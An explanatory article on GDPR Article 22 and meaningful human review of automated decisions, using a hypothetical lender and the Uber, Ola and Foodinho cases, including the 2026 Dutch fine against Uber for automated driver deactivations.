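# Human review of significant AI outputs and safeguards against inappropriate outcomes in commercial decision-making

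## Automated decisions, human review and the duty to prove compliance

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, without anyone seriously weighing the result. Banks, insurers, employers and online platforms use it because they have more cases than their staff could review, or than they want to pay staff to review. The systems make mistakes, and the usual remedy is to have a person check their decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets the main rules in the European Union. It lets a company automate the most serious of these decisions only on certain conditions, and the company must be able to prove that it met them.

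### A lender with 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan on a lender's website in one month. A model scores each applicant between 0 and 1,000 to estimate how likely they are to repay, and the website refuses the 3,000 people who score below 600.

The scoring is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The refusal is an automated decision, because the lender reaches it by technical means without meaningful human involvement. It is also a significant decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. Profiling and automated decisions often occur together, but either can occur alone. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that advised on EU law until 2018, gave an example of each in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*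 (2017). A speeding fine based purely on a camera's evidence is an automated decision without profiling. A bank that uses a credit score in a mortgage application is profiling its customer, but the decision is not automated if staff consider the score along with other things before granting the mortgage.

Now suppose the lender has two problems. A data supplier has added other people's unpaid debts to the files of 150 of the 3,000 refused applicants, who would otherwise have passed. The model also refuses half the applicants from one district (1,000 of 2,000) but only a quarter of those from everywhere else (2,000 of 8,000). How would the lender find out?

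It could use prior review, in which a person examines each output before the decision takes effect. At ten minutes a file, reviewing the 3,000 refusals would take 500 hours, or about three months of one employee's time. A careful reviewer may notice that a debt is in the wrong name and override the system's output before the applicant is harmed. But the reviewer will probably miss the problem with the district, since each file from it can look reasonable on its own. If staff read only the refusals, they will also never see anyone the model wrongly approved. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny.

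Review on request starts later, when an applicant contests the refusal and a person re-examines it. Applicants know things that are not in the file, for instance that they never owed the debt. But few may ask for a review. If 2% of the refused applicants contest, the lender gets 60 requests. If people with a wrong debt on file contest at the same rate as the rest, three of those requests concern the supplier's error and the other 147 wrong refusals stand. People with a wrong debt on file might well contest more often than others, but only if the lender told them that it refused them because of a debt.

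The third method is outcome monitoring, or checking many decisions together by sampling or statistics. Staff could draw 300 of the refusals at random and compare each file with the original documents. They should expect to find about 15 wrong debts, or 5%. The margin of error is about two and a half percentage points either way, so the lender would know that the error had affected between about 75 and 225 of its refusals, and which supplier to contact. A simple count by district would show the gap between 50% and 25%. It would not show that any particular refusal was wrong, or even that the model is unfair, because incomes and debts may differ between the districts, which someone would have to investigate. No sampling can show whether the people the lender refused would have repaid, so its own figures contain little evidence of the good borrowers it turned away.

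### From a French law to Article 22

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the legal rule to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision solely on automated processing if it involved an assessment of human behaviour. In Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive of October 1995, EU legislators turned this rule for judges into a general right for individuals that also covered decisions by companies. They carried the right into Article 22 of the GDPR, which explicitly mentions profiling and has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 also changed the threshold from decisions that significantly affect a person to those that "similarly significantly" do so. The Article 29 Working Party concluded that, under the new wording, the effect must be comparable in weight to a legal one.

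Britain replaced its version of the text with four new articles in February 2026, although the regulator's guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, still distinguishes decisions by whether a human was meaningfully involved. The European Commission has proposed rewriting the EU's version. An early draft by the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own position, so the EU's 2016 wording stands for now.

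### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies only to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Rijo notes that the EU's Court of Justice has since extended the meaning of "decision" to cover some credit scores.

Cancelling a contract is a legal effect, and so is denying someone a benefit that the law grants. To judge whether a decision has a similarly significant effect, the Article 29 Working Party looked at whether it could significantly affect a person's circumstances or choices, have long-lasting effects, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions about credit, jobs, health services and university places could all qualify. Most targeted advertising does not, though the Working Party thought that repeated adverts for high-interest loans, aimed at people already in financial difficulty, might. Article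 22 clearly covers the invented lender, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The Article 29 Working Party read Article 22(1) as a general prohibition on such decisions, which applies once the conditions hold, whether or not the person does anything. On that reading, the lender needs a legal ground before it sends the first refusal. The wording is less clear, because it gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions and stands in the chapter on individual rights, in a section headed partly "Right to object". A natural reading would let the lender go on refusing people automatically until one of them objected. The Working Party rejected that reading mainly because of the exceptions. One allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent, and it makes little sense to let people object to processing they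 have agreed to. Moreover, if every objection brought in a human, there would be no point in a separate list of cases where the company may decide by machine provided that it offers human intervention. The Working Party also pointed out that the same chapter contains duties to inform people which bind a company without any request.

It can find one in Article 22(2), where the European Parliament and Council listed three exceptions:

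- The decision is necessary for entering into, or performing, a contract between the person and the company.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A lender would normally rely on the first, where the difficulty is showing that the automated decision is "necessary". The Article 29 Working Party considered that it is not if the company has other effective and less intrusive ways to achieve the same end. It accepted that volume can make routine human involvement impractical, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and needs a machine to produce a shortlist. It is doubtful whether 3,000 refusals a month is enough, since a regulator could fairly ask why a business that lends to 7,000 people a month cannot pay three or four employees to read the files of those it turns away.

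Under Article 7, consent must be freely given, and one factor in judging that is whether the company made a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not need. People can also withdraw their consent at any time. A lender that relies on consent should therefore have another way to handle applicants who refuse, which means it already has the staff for human decisions. The second exception depends on legislation, such as the laws on monitoring fraud and tax evasion mentioned in the preamble.

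Article 22(3) requires a company that uses the contract or consent exception to provide safeguards. At a minimum, people must be able to obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller", express their point of view and contest the decision. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, here the lender. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards.

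All of this review happens on request. Article 22 does not require anyone to check a refusal before it goes out. If the lender adds meaningful human involvement before each decision, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 no longer applies to it. The lender can therefore either spend 500 hours on prior review or rely on an exception and review refusals on request, which would take 60 hours for 60 requests at a generous hour each. A company will prefer the second option because it takes less time, but it leaves most of the 150 wrong refusals in place.

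Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for special category data, which includes data on health and data that reveal ethnic origin, religious belief or trade union membership. A company may base an automated decision on such data only if one of the three exceptions applies, suitable safeguards are in place, and either the person has explicitly consented to the use of those data or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A lender whose model reads bank statements may use such data unintentionally, because a monthly union subscription or a payment to a clinic may affect the score. The restrictions also make outcome monitoring harder. To check whether its model refuses more people of one ethnic origin, the lender needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnic origin, and Article 9 prohibits processing such data, even for testing, unless one of that article's own exceptions applies.

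The clearest support for outcome monitoring is in recital 71. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They guide interpretation but are not binding like the articles. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 71 UK GDPR*, controllers should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling. They should also take measures to correct the factors that lead to inaccurate data, keep the risk of errors low, and prevent discriminatory effects on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. The recital also includes a safeguard missing from Article 22, the right to an explanation of the decision.

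The Article 29 Working Party issued practical guidelines on this. It recommended that controllers frequently check their data sets for bias, test their algorithms for discriminatory or unjustified results, repeat these checks for as long as they use the system, and feed the findings back into its design. A company that buys a model should get a contractual assurance that the supplier has tested it. To let people request a review, the Working Party suggested that a refusal include a link to an appeals process, with a time limit for the review and a named contact. These are recommendations by an advisory body, though an influential one. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines on the day the GDPR began to apply, according to Rijo.

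### What makes human involvement meaningful

Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so companies have a reason to claim human involvement even when they have little evidence of it. The Article 29 Working Party wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

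To meet the test in the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities set much the same standard for a person who re-examines a decision on request, adding that this reviewer should assess the case thoroughly and consider everything the applicant has sent.

At the lender, a clerk who can only forward doubtful cases to a manager who never reopens them has no authority. A temporary worker who has never learned what lowers a score lacks the competence to disagree with one. A busy company is most likely to fail the requirement to consider all relevant data. If the lender gives the 3,000 refusals to one employee who works 37.5 hours a week, each file gets 45 seconds, which is too little time to compare an application form, a credit record and a list of debts. A reviewer whose screen shows only the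 score and the word "refuse" also fails this requirement, because the relevant data are missing.

The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no target for how often reviewers should disagree with the system. A target would be a poor test, because a 1% override rate on refusals could mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the model is good. In the invented case, 5% of refusals are based on somebody else's debt, so a team that overrides none of those refusals is not reading the files. An override rate is therefore informative only when compared with an independent estimate of the error rate, which has to come from outcome monitoring.

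The test also has a gap, because a company can establish a reviewer's authority and competence from a job description and a training record, neither of which shows that the reviewer uses them. A reviewer with full power to change a result, all the data on screen and plenty of time can still accept whatever the system recommends, and automation bias is a reason to expect this.

### What the company has to do and record

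Under data protection law's general accountability rule, Article 5(2), the controller is responsible for complying with the principles in Article 5(1), including fairness and accuracy, and must be able to "demonstrate compliance" with them. The lender therefore has to review decisions well and keep evidence of each review. If the national regulator asks whether anyone considered a certain applicant's file in March, the lender must be able to show that someone did.

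Article 24 of the GDPR requires the controller to put in place technical and organisational measures suited to the risk, including written policies where proportionate. The controller must be able to show that these measures work as the law requires, and must update them where necessary. A lender, for example, would need a procedure that states who reviews refusals, what they look at and when they may override a refusal. If sampling then found refusals based on the wrong debts, the lender would struggle to defend leaving the procedure unchanged.

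Article 25 requires the controller to build safeguards into the processing when it chooses its methods as well as when it uses them. A review step that the lender adds after complaints come in is late by this standard. To build the step in from the start, the lender could, for example, have the website hold a refusal until a reviewer releases it, show the reviewer the application next to the score, and let an override change the outcome without a second approval from the sales department.

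Under Article 35 the controller must write an impact assessment, an analysis of risks and safeguards, before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The article expressly lists systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, if the company bases significant decisions on it. Because this provision does not include the word "solely", the Article 29 Working Party read the duty as covering decisions in which humans take part. Human review before a decision may free the lender from Article 22, but the lender must still write the assessment.

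The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out the measures against those risks. Under the guidelines, the controller should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. A regulator can later compare this record with the lender's practice. The lender must revisit the assessment at least when the risk changes, as it might with a new model or a higher cut-off. If the assessment shows that the risk would be high without measures to reduce it, the lender must consult the regulator under Article 36 before starting the processing. The regulator then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more in complex cases.

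None of these articles requires a log of individual reviews. The register of processing that Article 30 requires covers purposes, categories of data and recipients, but not who reviewed a case or what they decided. Yet a company would probably struggle to prove meaningful involvement without a log. A useful log would record who reviewed each case and when, which data they had in front of them, what they decided and why. It can also be evidence against the company, since 3,000 entries at 45-second intervals would show that the review was a formality. The entries are personal data, so the lender must also set a date for deleting them that leaves enough time to answer complaints and regulators.

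### Who decides, who reviews and who advises

The controller is responsible for the decision, and this is normally the company, not the employee who approved it. The company remains responsible if it hires a supplier to run the model. A supplier that handles data on the lender's behalf is a processor, and under Article 28 it must follow the lender's documented instructions, allow audits and provide the information needed to show that it has met its obligations. If it starts to determine the purposes and means itself, the law treats it as a controller too.

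Operational staff carry out the review. At a lender, these would be underwriters, who assess credit applications. They work under the company's instructions, and their decision counts as the company's. The GDPR does not specify the reviewer's job title, so the company has to choose people who can pass the Working Party's test.

The data protection officer, by contrast, is an independent adviser who monitors an organisation's compliance with data protection law. A company must appoint one if its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or consist of handling special category data on a large scale. Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the officer advises the company and its staff, monitors compliance (including training and audits), advises on the impact assessment when asked, and deals with the regulator. These tasks do not include approving loans or writing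 the impact assessment, which the controller must carry out after seeking the officer's advice. Under Article 38, the company may not instruct officers in how they do these tasks or punish them for doing them, and officers report directly to the highest level of management.

A data protection officer may hold another post in the company if it creates no conflict of interests, under Article 38(6). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained this condition in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a German employment dispute. The employee, FC, chaired the works council, which represents staff, and from 2015 was also data protection officer for X-FAB and several related companies. The companies removed FC as officer in December 2017 at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority. FC sued and won in two courts. X-FAB appealed to the Federal Labour Court, arguing that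 the two posts were incompatible, and that court referred the question to the CJEU.

The judges held that an officer may generally have other duties, but not tasks that involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the officer has to review those objectives and methods independently. Whether a given post creates this conflict depends on the organisation and its internal rules, so the CJEU left the question about the works council to the German court. The CJEU also held that national laws protecting officers from dismissal may not prevent the dismissal of an officer who has such a conflict.

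By this standard, the lender's officer could not choose the model, select its input data or set the cut-off at 600, because the officer would later have to judge, as an independent monitor, whether those choices were lawful.

It is less clear whether an officer may decide individual appeals. An underwriter who reverses one refusal does not determine the objectives or methods of the lender's processing, so the ruling does not clearly forbid an officer from doing the same. But the CJEU also said, more broadly, that officers cannot have duties that could impair their work as officers. That work includes checking whether the lender handles appeals properly, and an officer who had decided the 60 appeals would be auditing their own decisions. It is safer for underwriters to decide the appeals and for the officer to sample the closed files and report the findings to the board.

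## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

Uber runs an app that matches passengers with drivers, who can earn through it only while their accounts are active. Between 2018 and 2022, its software suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or because passengers rated them badly. The Dutch data protection authority found that nobody had looked at these cases before the suspensions, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000.

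By then four drivers had taken Uber to court in Amsterdam over a later stage of the same process, the permanent closure of accounts for fraud. Uber said that two employees had reviewed every case. The drivers lost in 2021, but three of them won on appeal in 2023 because Uber could not show that the review was more than a formality.

### How drivers lost their accounts

Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings, and drivers could lose their accounts over either, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Uber looked for fraud with a program called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the court case by the law firm BDK Advokati. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling based on the authority's decision, gives two examples of what the systems treated as fraud: taking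 unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

Uber's software automatically imposed a temporary block on drivers suspected of fraud. Uber said that its operational risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that it closed an account permanently only if two members of the team agreed. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, low ratings led to automatic temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to automatic permanent deactivation. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations.

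Each of these signals can mislead. A driver who takes a long route may be inflating the fare or avoiding a closed bridge, and one who accepts a trip and never completes it may have had a flat tyre. A route record does not show what the driver intended, and a low average rating does not show why passengers were dissatisfied. In most of these cases, the driver is the one who can explain what happened, so a reviewer who never contacts the driver lacks the most useful evidence.

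The four drivers in the Amsterdam case could not get a review on request either. Uber told them that its decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts, BDK Advokati reports. The messages to three of them did not specify what they had done wrong. In an email of August 2020, Uber also said that it might notify the police in certain circumstances. The court of appeal later noted that the drivers could no longer earn back what they had invested in their work, and that an accusation of fraud could affect their taxi licences.

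### The district court accepts Uber's description

The British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) began its challenge to these dismissals in October 2020, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The Amsterdam district court ruled on the dispute about human review on 11 March 2021, deciding claims by four drivers from Britain and Portugal. The reinstatement order in the blog post's title comes from a separate judgment.

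Uber told the court that its software only produced a signal. A specialised team then used internal protocols and its own experience to investigate the facts and confirm or rule out fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the ruling, two members of this team had to agree before a driver could be deactivated. The judges found "meaningful human intervention", as the Dutch law firm De Clercq reported, and therefore concluded that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply.

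They reached this conclusion without testing Uber's description. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that in Dutch civil procedure a statement counts as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested this one. The three scholars still thought the outcome clear-cut, because a whole team had taken the decisions. This was a reasonable reading of the procedure as Uber described it, but nobody had yet asked whether the team worked that way.

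Requiring two people to agree on a deactivation can be a strong safeguard, because either can stop it. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of false accusations. If they judge independently, both will miss only 9%. If the second reviewer just confirms what the first one wrote, or both rely only on the software's signal, the figure stays at 30%. The written procedure is the same in each case, so a court needs evidence of what the two employees did.

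The drivers also lost their claim to information about how the software worked, because that claim depended on the decision being automated. The court did give two of the four drivers access to the personal data behind the decision, because Uber had not specified what fraud it accused them of and they could not check whether it had used correct data.

### The court of appeal asks for evidence

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the four drivers. Uber gave almost the same account as before, saying that the software produced a signal and two employees made the decision, under protocols that required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's information. But the drivers now argued that there had been no meaningful human intervention, and the judges looked for evidence to support Uber's account.

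The appeal judges held that Uber had not shown its employees' review of the decisions to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati reports that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that there was no evidence it had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), by the drivers' campaign group Worker Info Exchange, quotes a passage saying that Uber had also not made clear "what the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees in question are". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on the conversation.

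Uber lost on appeal because it could not prove that its reviewers in Kraków had investigated the software's signals carefully, which is how the accountability principle in Article 5(2) is supposed to work. The reviewers may have done so, and the court of appeal did not find that they had approved the signals without reading the files. In the district court, the drivers had lost because they had not disputed what happened in an office they had never seen.

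The fourth driver, whom BDK Advokati calls plaintiff 3, lost again. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute this. The judges considered it plausible enough that a human had really intervened. An interview can help a company by bringing out an innocent explanation that is missing from the data. It also gives someone outside the company first-hand knowledge that the review took place. It is weaker evidence of the reviewer's authority, because an employee can interview a driver without having the power to reopen the account.

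Whether drivers were entitled to an explanation also depended on human involvement. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but judges and regulators disagree about which decisions it covers. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the appeal rulings, reports that the court limited the right to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Metikoš, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, criticised this reading and preferred the Austrian data protection authority's, which in 2020 granted a request for such information about a decision that was not fully automated.

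The court's reading makes it hard for drivers to show that a human review was a formality. To do so, a driver needs to know how the software and the reviewers reached their decision. But if the company claims that a person decided, the driver has to rebut that claim before becoming entitled to information about the software. Drivers can still request their own personal data, though it may not show how much the software's signal influenced the decision. Courts could largely solve this problem by requiring companies to support any claim of human involvement with evidence from the start, which is close to what the court of appeal did in practice.

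The three successful drivers were entitled to learn, at an aggregated level, which factors Uber had considered and how much weight each had carried. Uber objected that its fraud detection methods were trade secrets that fraudsters and competitors could exploit. The judges accepted that a company may protect such secrets but did not accept that this justified withholding everything. Uber then failed to provide what the court had ordered. In October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties over the explanations owed to two drivers, and €4,000 for each further day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The union added that the judge had questioned whether Uber was withholding the information on purpose.

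### Ola and decisions that nobody reviews

On the same day, the court of appeal ruled on Ola, a competitor of Uber whose drivers had asked how its systems assessed them. The main difficulty in that case was whether the decisions affected drivers enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply, whereas in the Uber case the effect was obvious and the parties argued about human involvement. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on Ola lists the effect on drivers as one of the legal questions.

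In 2021, the district court took a narrow view of which automated decisions were significant. According to Gellert and colleagues, Ola's system automatically fined drivers for rides it classified as invalid. The judges held that these penalties and deductions were significant because they affected drivers' rights under their contracts, and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and the role they played. The drivers had not proved that Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities or allocation of trips had significant effects.

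The drivers won more on appeal. Worker Info Exchange reports that Ola had to give meaningful information about the earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" it used to allocate work and fares. Metikoš adds that the information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Ola's trade-secret defence failed for the same reason as Uber's.

A third ruling that day concerned how Uber prices trips and distributes them among drivers. The judges considered the effect of the prices "taken as a whole", because the system sets one for every passenger and together they determine a driver's income. Having an employee review each decision beforehand is a reasonable safeguard for account closures but not for pricing, because an employee cannot approve every fare while the passenger waits. A reviewer who saw a single fare also could not tell whether the driver's income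 was falling over the year.

Outcome monitoring suits such decisions better, and the first large attempt at it came from outside Uber. In 2026 a foundation brought a collective action on behalf of drivers in seven countries, claiming that Uber's automated pay and trip allocation breach Article 22. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, the consultancy Oxera analysed actual trips the foundation had obtained through data access requests. It estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In Britain the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337. The figures are preliminary and the claimant paid for them, and they do not by themselves prove that the algorithm caused the losses. But Uber holds the complete data and could run the same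 comparison every month.

### The fine of 2026

The regulators' case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The European Data Protection Board counts 171 drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the GDPR's one-stop-shop procedure made the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), responsible for the investigation. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the CNIL worked with the AP on the inspections, the analysis of the evidence and the review of the draft decision.

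The decision is dated 17 August 2026, and the AP announced it on 21 August. The AP found that Uber had breached Article 22 by deactivating accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and both temporarily and permanently for low ratings. According to the CNIL, the reason was the "complete absence of human intervention". The court of appeal had judged the quality of a review, but the AP did not need to because it found that there had been none. The CNIL and the European Data Protection Board do not list permanent deactivation for fraud, the subject of the Amsterdam litigation, among the infringements.

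The AP also found a breach of Article 13, which requires a company that collects personal data to tell people about any automated decisions it makes under Article 22, including the logic involved and the likely consequences. A general notice is probably not enough. BDK Advokati reports that Uber's privacy notice, in the period the court of appeal examined, mentioned automated decisions and gave the deactivation of users who commit fraud as an example. A driver who read it would have learned that software might close the account, but not what kind of driving or what rating could lead to that.

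The notice also complicates Uber's defence in the Amsterdam case, because Uber told its users that it automated such deactivations but told the judges that two employees decided them. Both statements could be true if the notice referred only to the temporary block, but a company that wants to prove human involvement should describe its procedure the same way to everyone.

For breaches of these articles, the GDPR allows a fine of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. PPC Land gives Uber's 2025 turnover as about €44.5 billion, citing the AP. The ceiling was therefore:

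0.04 × €44.5 billion = €1.78 billion

The €824.99 million fine is about 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum. According to Sterling, only the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 is higher. The AP had fined Uber three times before, including €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. Both fines followed from the same French complaint.

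### What Uber disputes

Uber called the fine disproportionate. According to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber's safeguards include human reviews and a chance for drivers to appeal. The Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber's better procedures cannot make the earlier ones lawful, but they might count in its favour when a court considers the amount of the fine.

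The main factual dispute is whether Uber automated permanent deactivation for low ratings. The AP found that computers sometimes did this alone, while Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* does this, which would suggest that it once did. Since that article draws on what Uber told Reuters, the Reuters version is probably more accurate. Uber's system records should settle the question, because they would show whether an employee had acted before each account closed.

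Uber replied that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate the suspended accounts without human review. This does not contradict the finding that software imposed the suspensions. It remains an open legal question whether losing access for a short time affects a driver as seriously as Article 22 requires. By the Article 29 Working Party's criteria, a one-hour block on a quiet morning would hardly qualify, but a ten-day block probably would for a driver who pays rent from the fares. The AP and the CNIL stressed that blocked drivers had no income from the platform.

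| Decision | Human involvement according to Uber | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary block for suspected fraud | Blocks usually brief; no claim of review beforehand | AP: automated |
| Permanent deactivation for fraud | Two employees had to agree | Court of appeal: not proven for three drivers, plausible for one |
| Temporary deactivation for low ratings | General statement that its policies include human review | AP: automated |
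| Permanent deactivation for low ratings | Never automated | AP: sometimes automated |

Uber also argues that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The number of people affected is one factor regulators must consider when they set a fine. But Uber's figure covers only one of the five years and leaves out everyone it suspended on suspicion of fraud, a group that may be much larger. The AP has not published a total, according to PPC Land.

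The figure also weakens Uber's possible defence that it had too many cases for humans to review. Reviewing 126 cases at an hour each would take one employee less than four weeks. It is hard to see why a company with a turnover of €44.5 billion could not manage this. The European Commission's pending proposal to rewrite Article 22 would make the defence easier because, according to PPC Land, it would let a company automate a decision even where a human could have made it.

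Uber has a better case for automating the temporary blocks. A driver who is cheating can overcharge more passengers before a reviewer gets to the file, and there may be thousands of signals to review. Uber could block first and have a person look within hours, but if the block is itself a significant decision, that is too late to count as prior review. Uber would then need one of the exceptions and the safeguards that go with it. It could also choose a milder measure, such as holding back the disputed part of a fare, though the Amsterdam judges treated Ola's automatic deductions as significant decisions too.

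Uber's appeal is at an early stage, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that there was no final judicial decision. Uber is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge, so the amount of the new fine may well change. According to Sterling, PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

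### The records that Uber would have needed

Suppose Uber's software flags a driver's detour as possible fraud at 14:02. An employee opens the file at 14:40, sees that the route was twice as long as usual and messages the driver to ask why. The driver replies with a photograph of a closed bridge. The employee checks the closure and rejects the fraud signal at 15:25, so the account stays open. If the system saved the times, the data on the employee's screen, the message, the reply and the reason for the decision, Uber could show a judge that a person had considered the case and had the power to override the software.

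Uber could have answered most of the court of appeal's questions with a few hundred such files. The judges wanted to know how the employees influenced the result, and the most convincing evidence would have been cases in which employees disagreed with the software. Uber could have added monthly counts of the signals the team received, the drivers it contacted and the accounts it reopened. To interpret those counts, Uber would have needed to re-examine a random sample of closed cases, ideally with employees who did not know the original decisions.

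To prove that the reviewers were competent, Uber could have produced their job descriptions, training records and the protocols they followed, with the dates on which each version applied. A log that identifies employees by code instead of name would still let a court see who decided what and how long they spent on it, while a separate list links the codes to people and their qualifications. Because the procedure required two employees to agree, the log should also show that each opened the evidence and recorded a conclusion before seeing the other's.

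Deactivations based on ratings require less documentation, since the dispute is about whether any human acted. If the software can only propose a permanent deactivation, and the account stays open until an employee approves it, the simplest proof is an entry with an employee's code before each closure. The design document and access settings would show that the software had no other way to close an account. For temporary blocks, Uber would need records of when each one started and ended, which would also let it prove its claim that they were usually brief.

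In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) opened a consultation on meaningful human intervention. PPC Land reports that the AP's draft required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. In a survey the AP published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that the law entitles them to have a person step in. A company that offers review on request should therefore keep proof that it told each driver about this option and record how many drivers used it. If almost no drivers request a review, this could mean that the decisions are good or that the drivers never learned they could object.

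Uber must also keep these records long enough for an investigation to use them. The AP's case covered events from 2018, the French complaint arrived in 2020 and the fine followed in 2026, so the oldest records would have been eight years old by then. Uber could still have deleted routine records after a fixed period, but once it learned of the complaint, it would have had to keep any that might be relevant.

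## Food delivery in Italy and the EU law on platform work

Uber's drivers went to court over lost accounts. Food delivery riders also face less visible automated decisions about who gets to work at times such as Saturday evening. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, examined such decisions at two companies and fined both in 2021. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, received a €2.6 million fine in June, and Deliveroo's Italian company received a €2.5 million fine in July. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million, partly for faults it had already ordered the company to correct.

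An EU directive adopted in 2024 turns much of what the Garante ordered into general rules and protects reviewers who override the software. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but only four met the deadline.

### The score that decided who could work

When the Garante inspected Foodinho in July 2019, the company had 18,684 riders in Italy, who used an app to book one-hour shifts, or slots. Foodinho forecast how many riders each slot needed and opened that many places. Riders with a high "excellence score" saw the calendar before the others, so the best slots could fill before low-scoring riders had a chance to book. Foodinho said it kept some places open regardless of score, but did not say how many.

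The first decision, Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), gives the weights of the five elements in the score:

| Element | Weight |
|---|---|
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% |
| Orders offered, punctual check-in, and acceptance of orders within 30 seconds | 35% |
| Customer ratings | 15% |
| Orders delivered | 10% |
| Ratings by restaurants and shops | 5% |

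The software scored riders on their last 50 orders, and only negative ratings affected the score. A customer who gave a thumbs-down had to choose a reason, and Foodinho counted the rating only if the reason was that the courier was unprofessional or had transported the goods badly. It ignored complaints about slow delivery, which may be the restaurant's fault. But a reviewer would find "unprofessional" the hardest complaint to verify.

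An internal Glovo document, which the Spanish data protection authority had obtained, describes how the software converted the ratings from restaurants and shops. The wording is loose, but it probably means:

rating element = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of negative ratings)

On this reading, five bad ratings from businesses in 50 orders reduced the element to zero, even if the businesses were happy with the other 45. The element had a weight of 5%, so each bad rating lowered the overall score by one point out of 100. If Foodinho treated customer ratings the same way, each bad customer rating lowered the score by three points.

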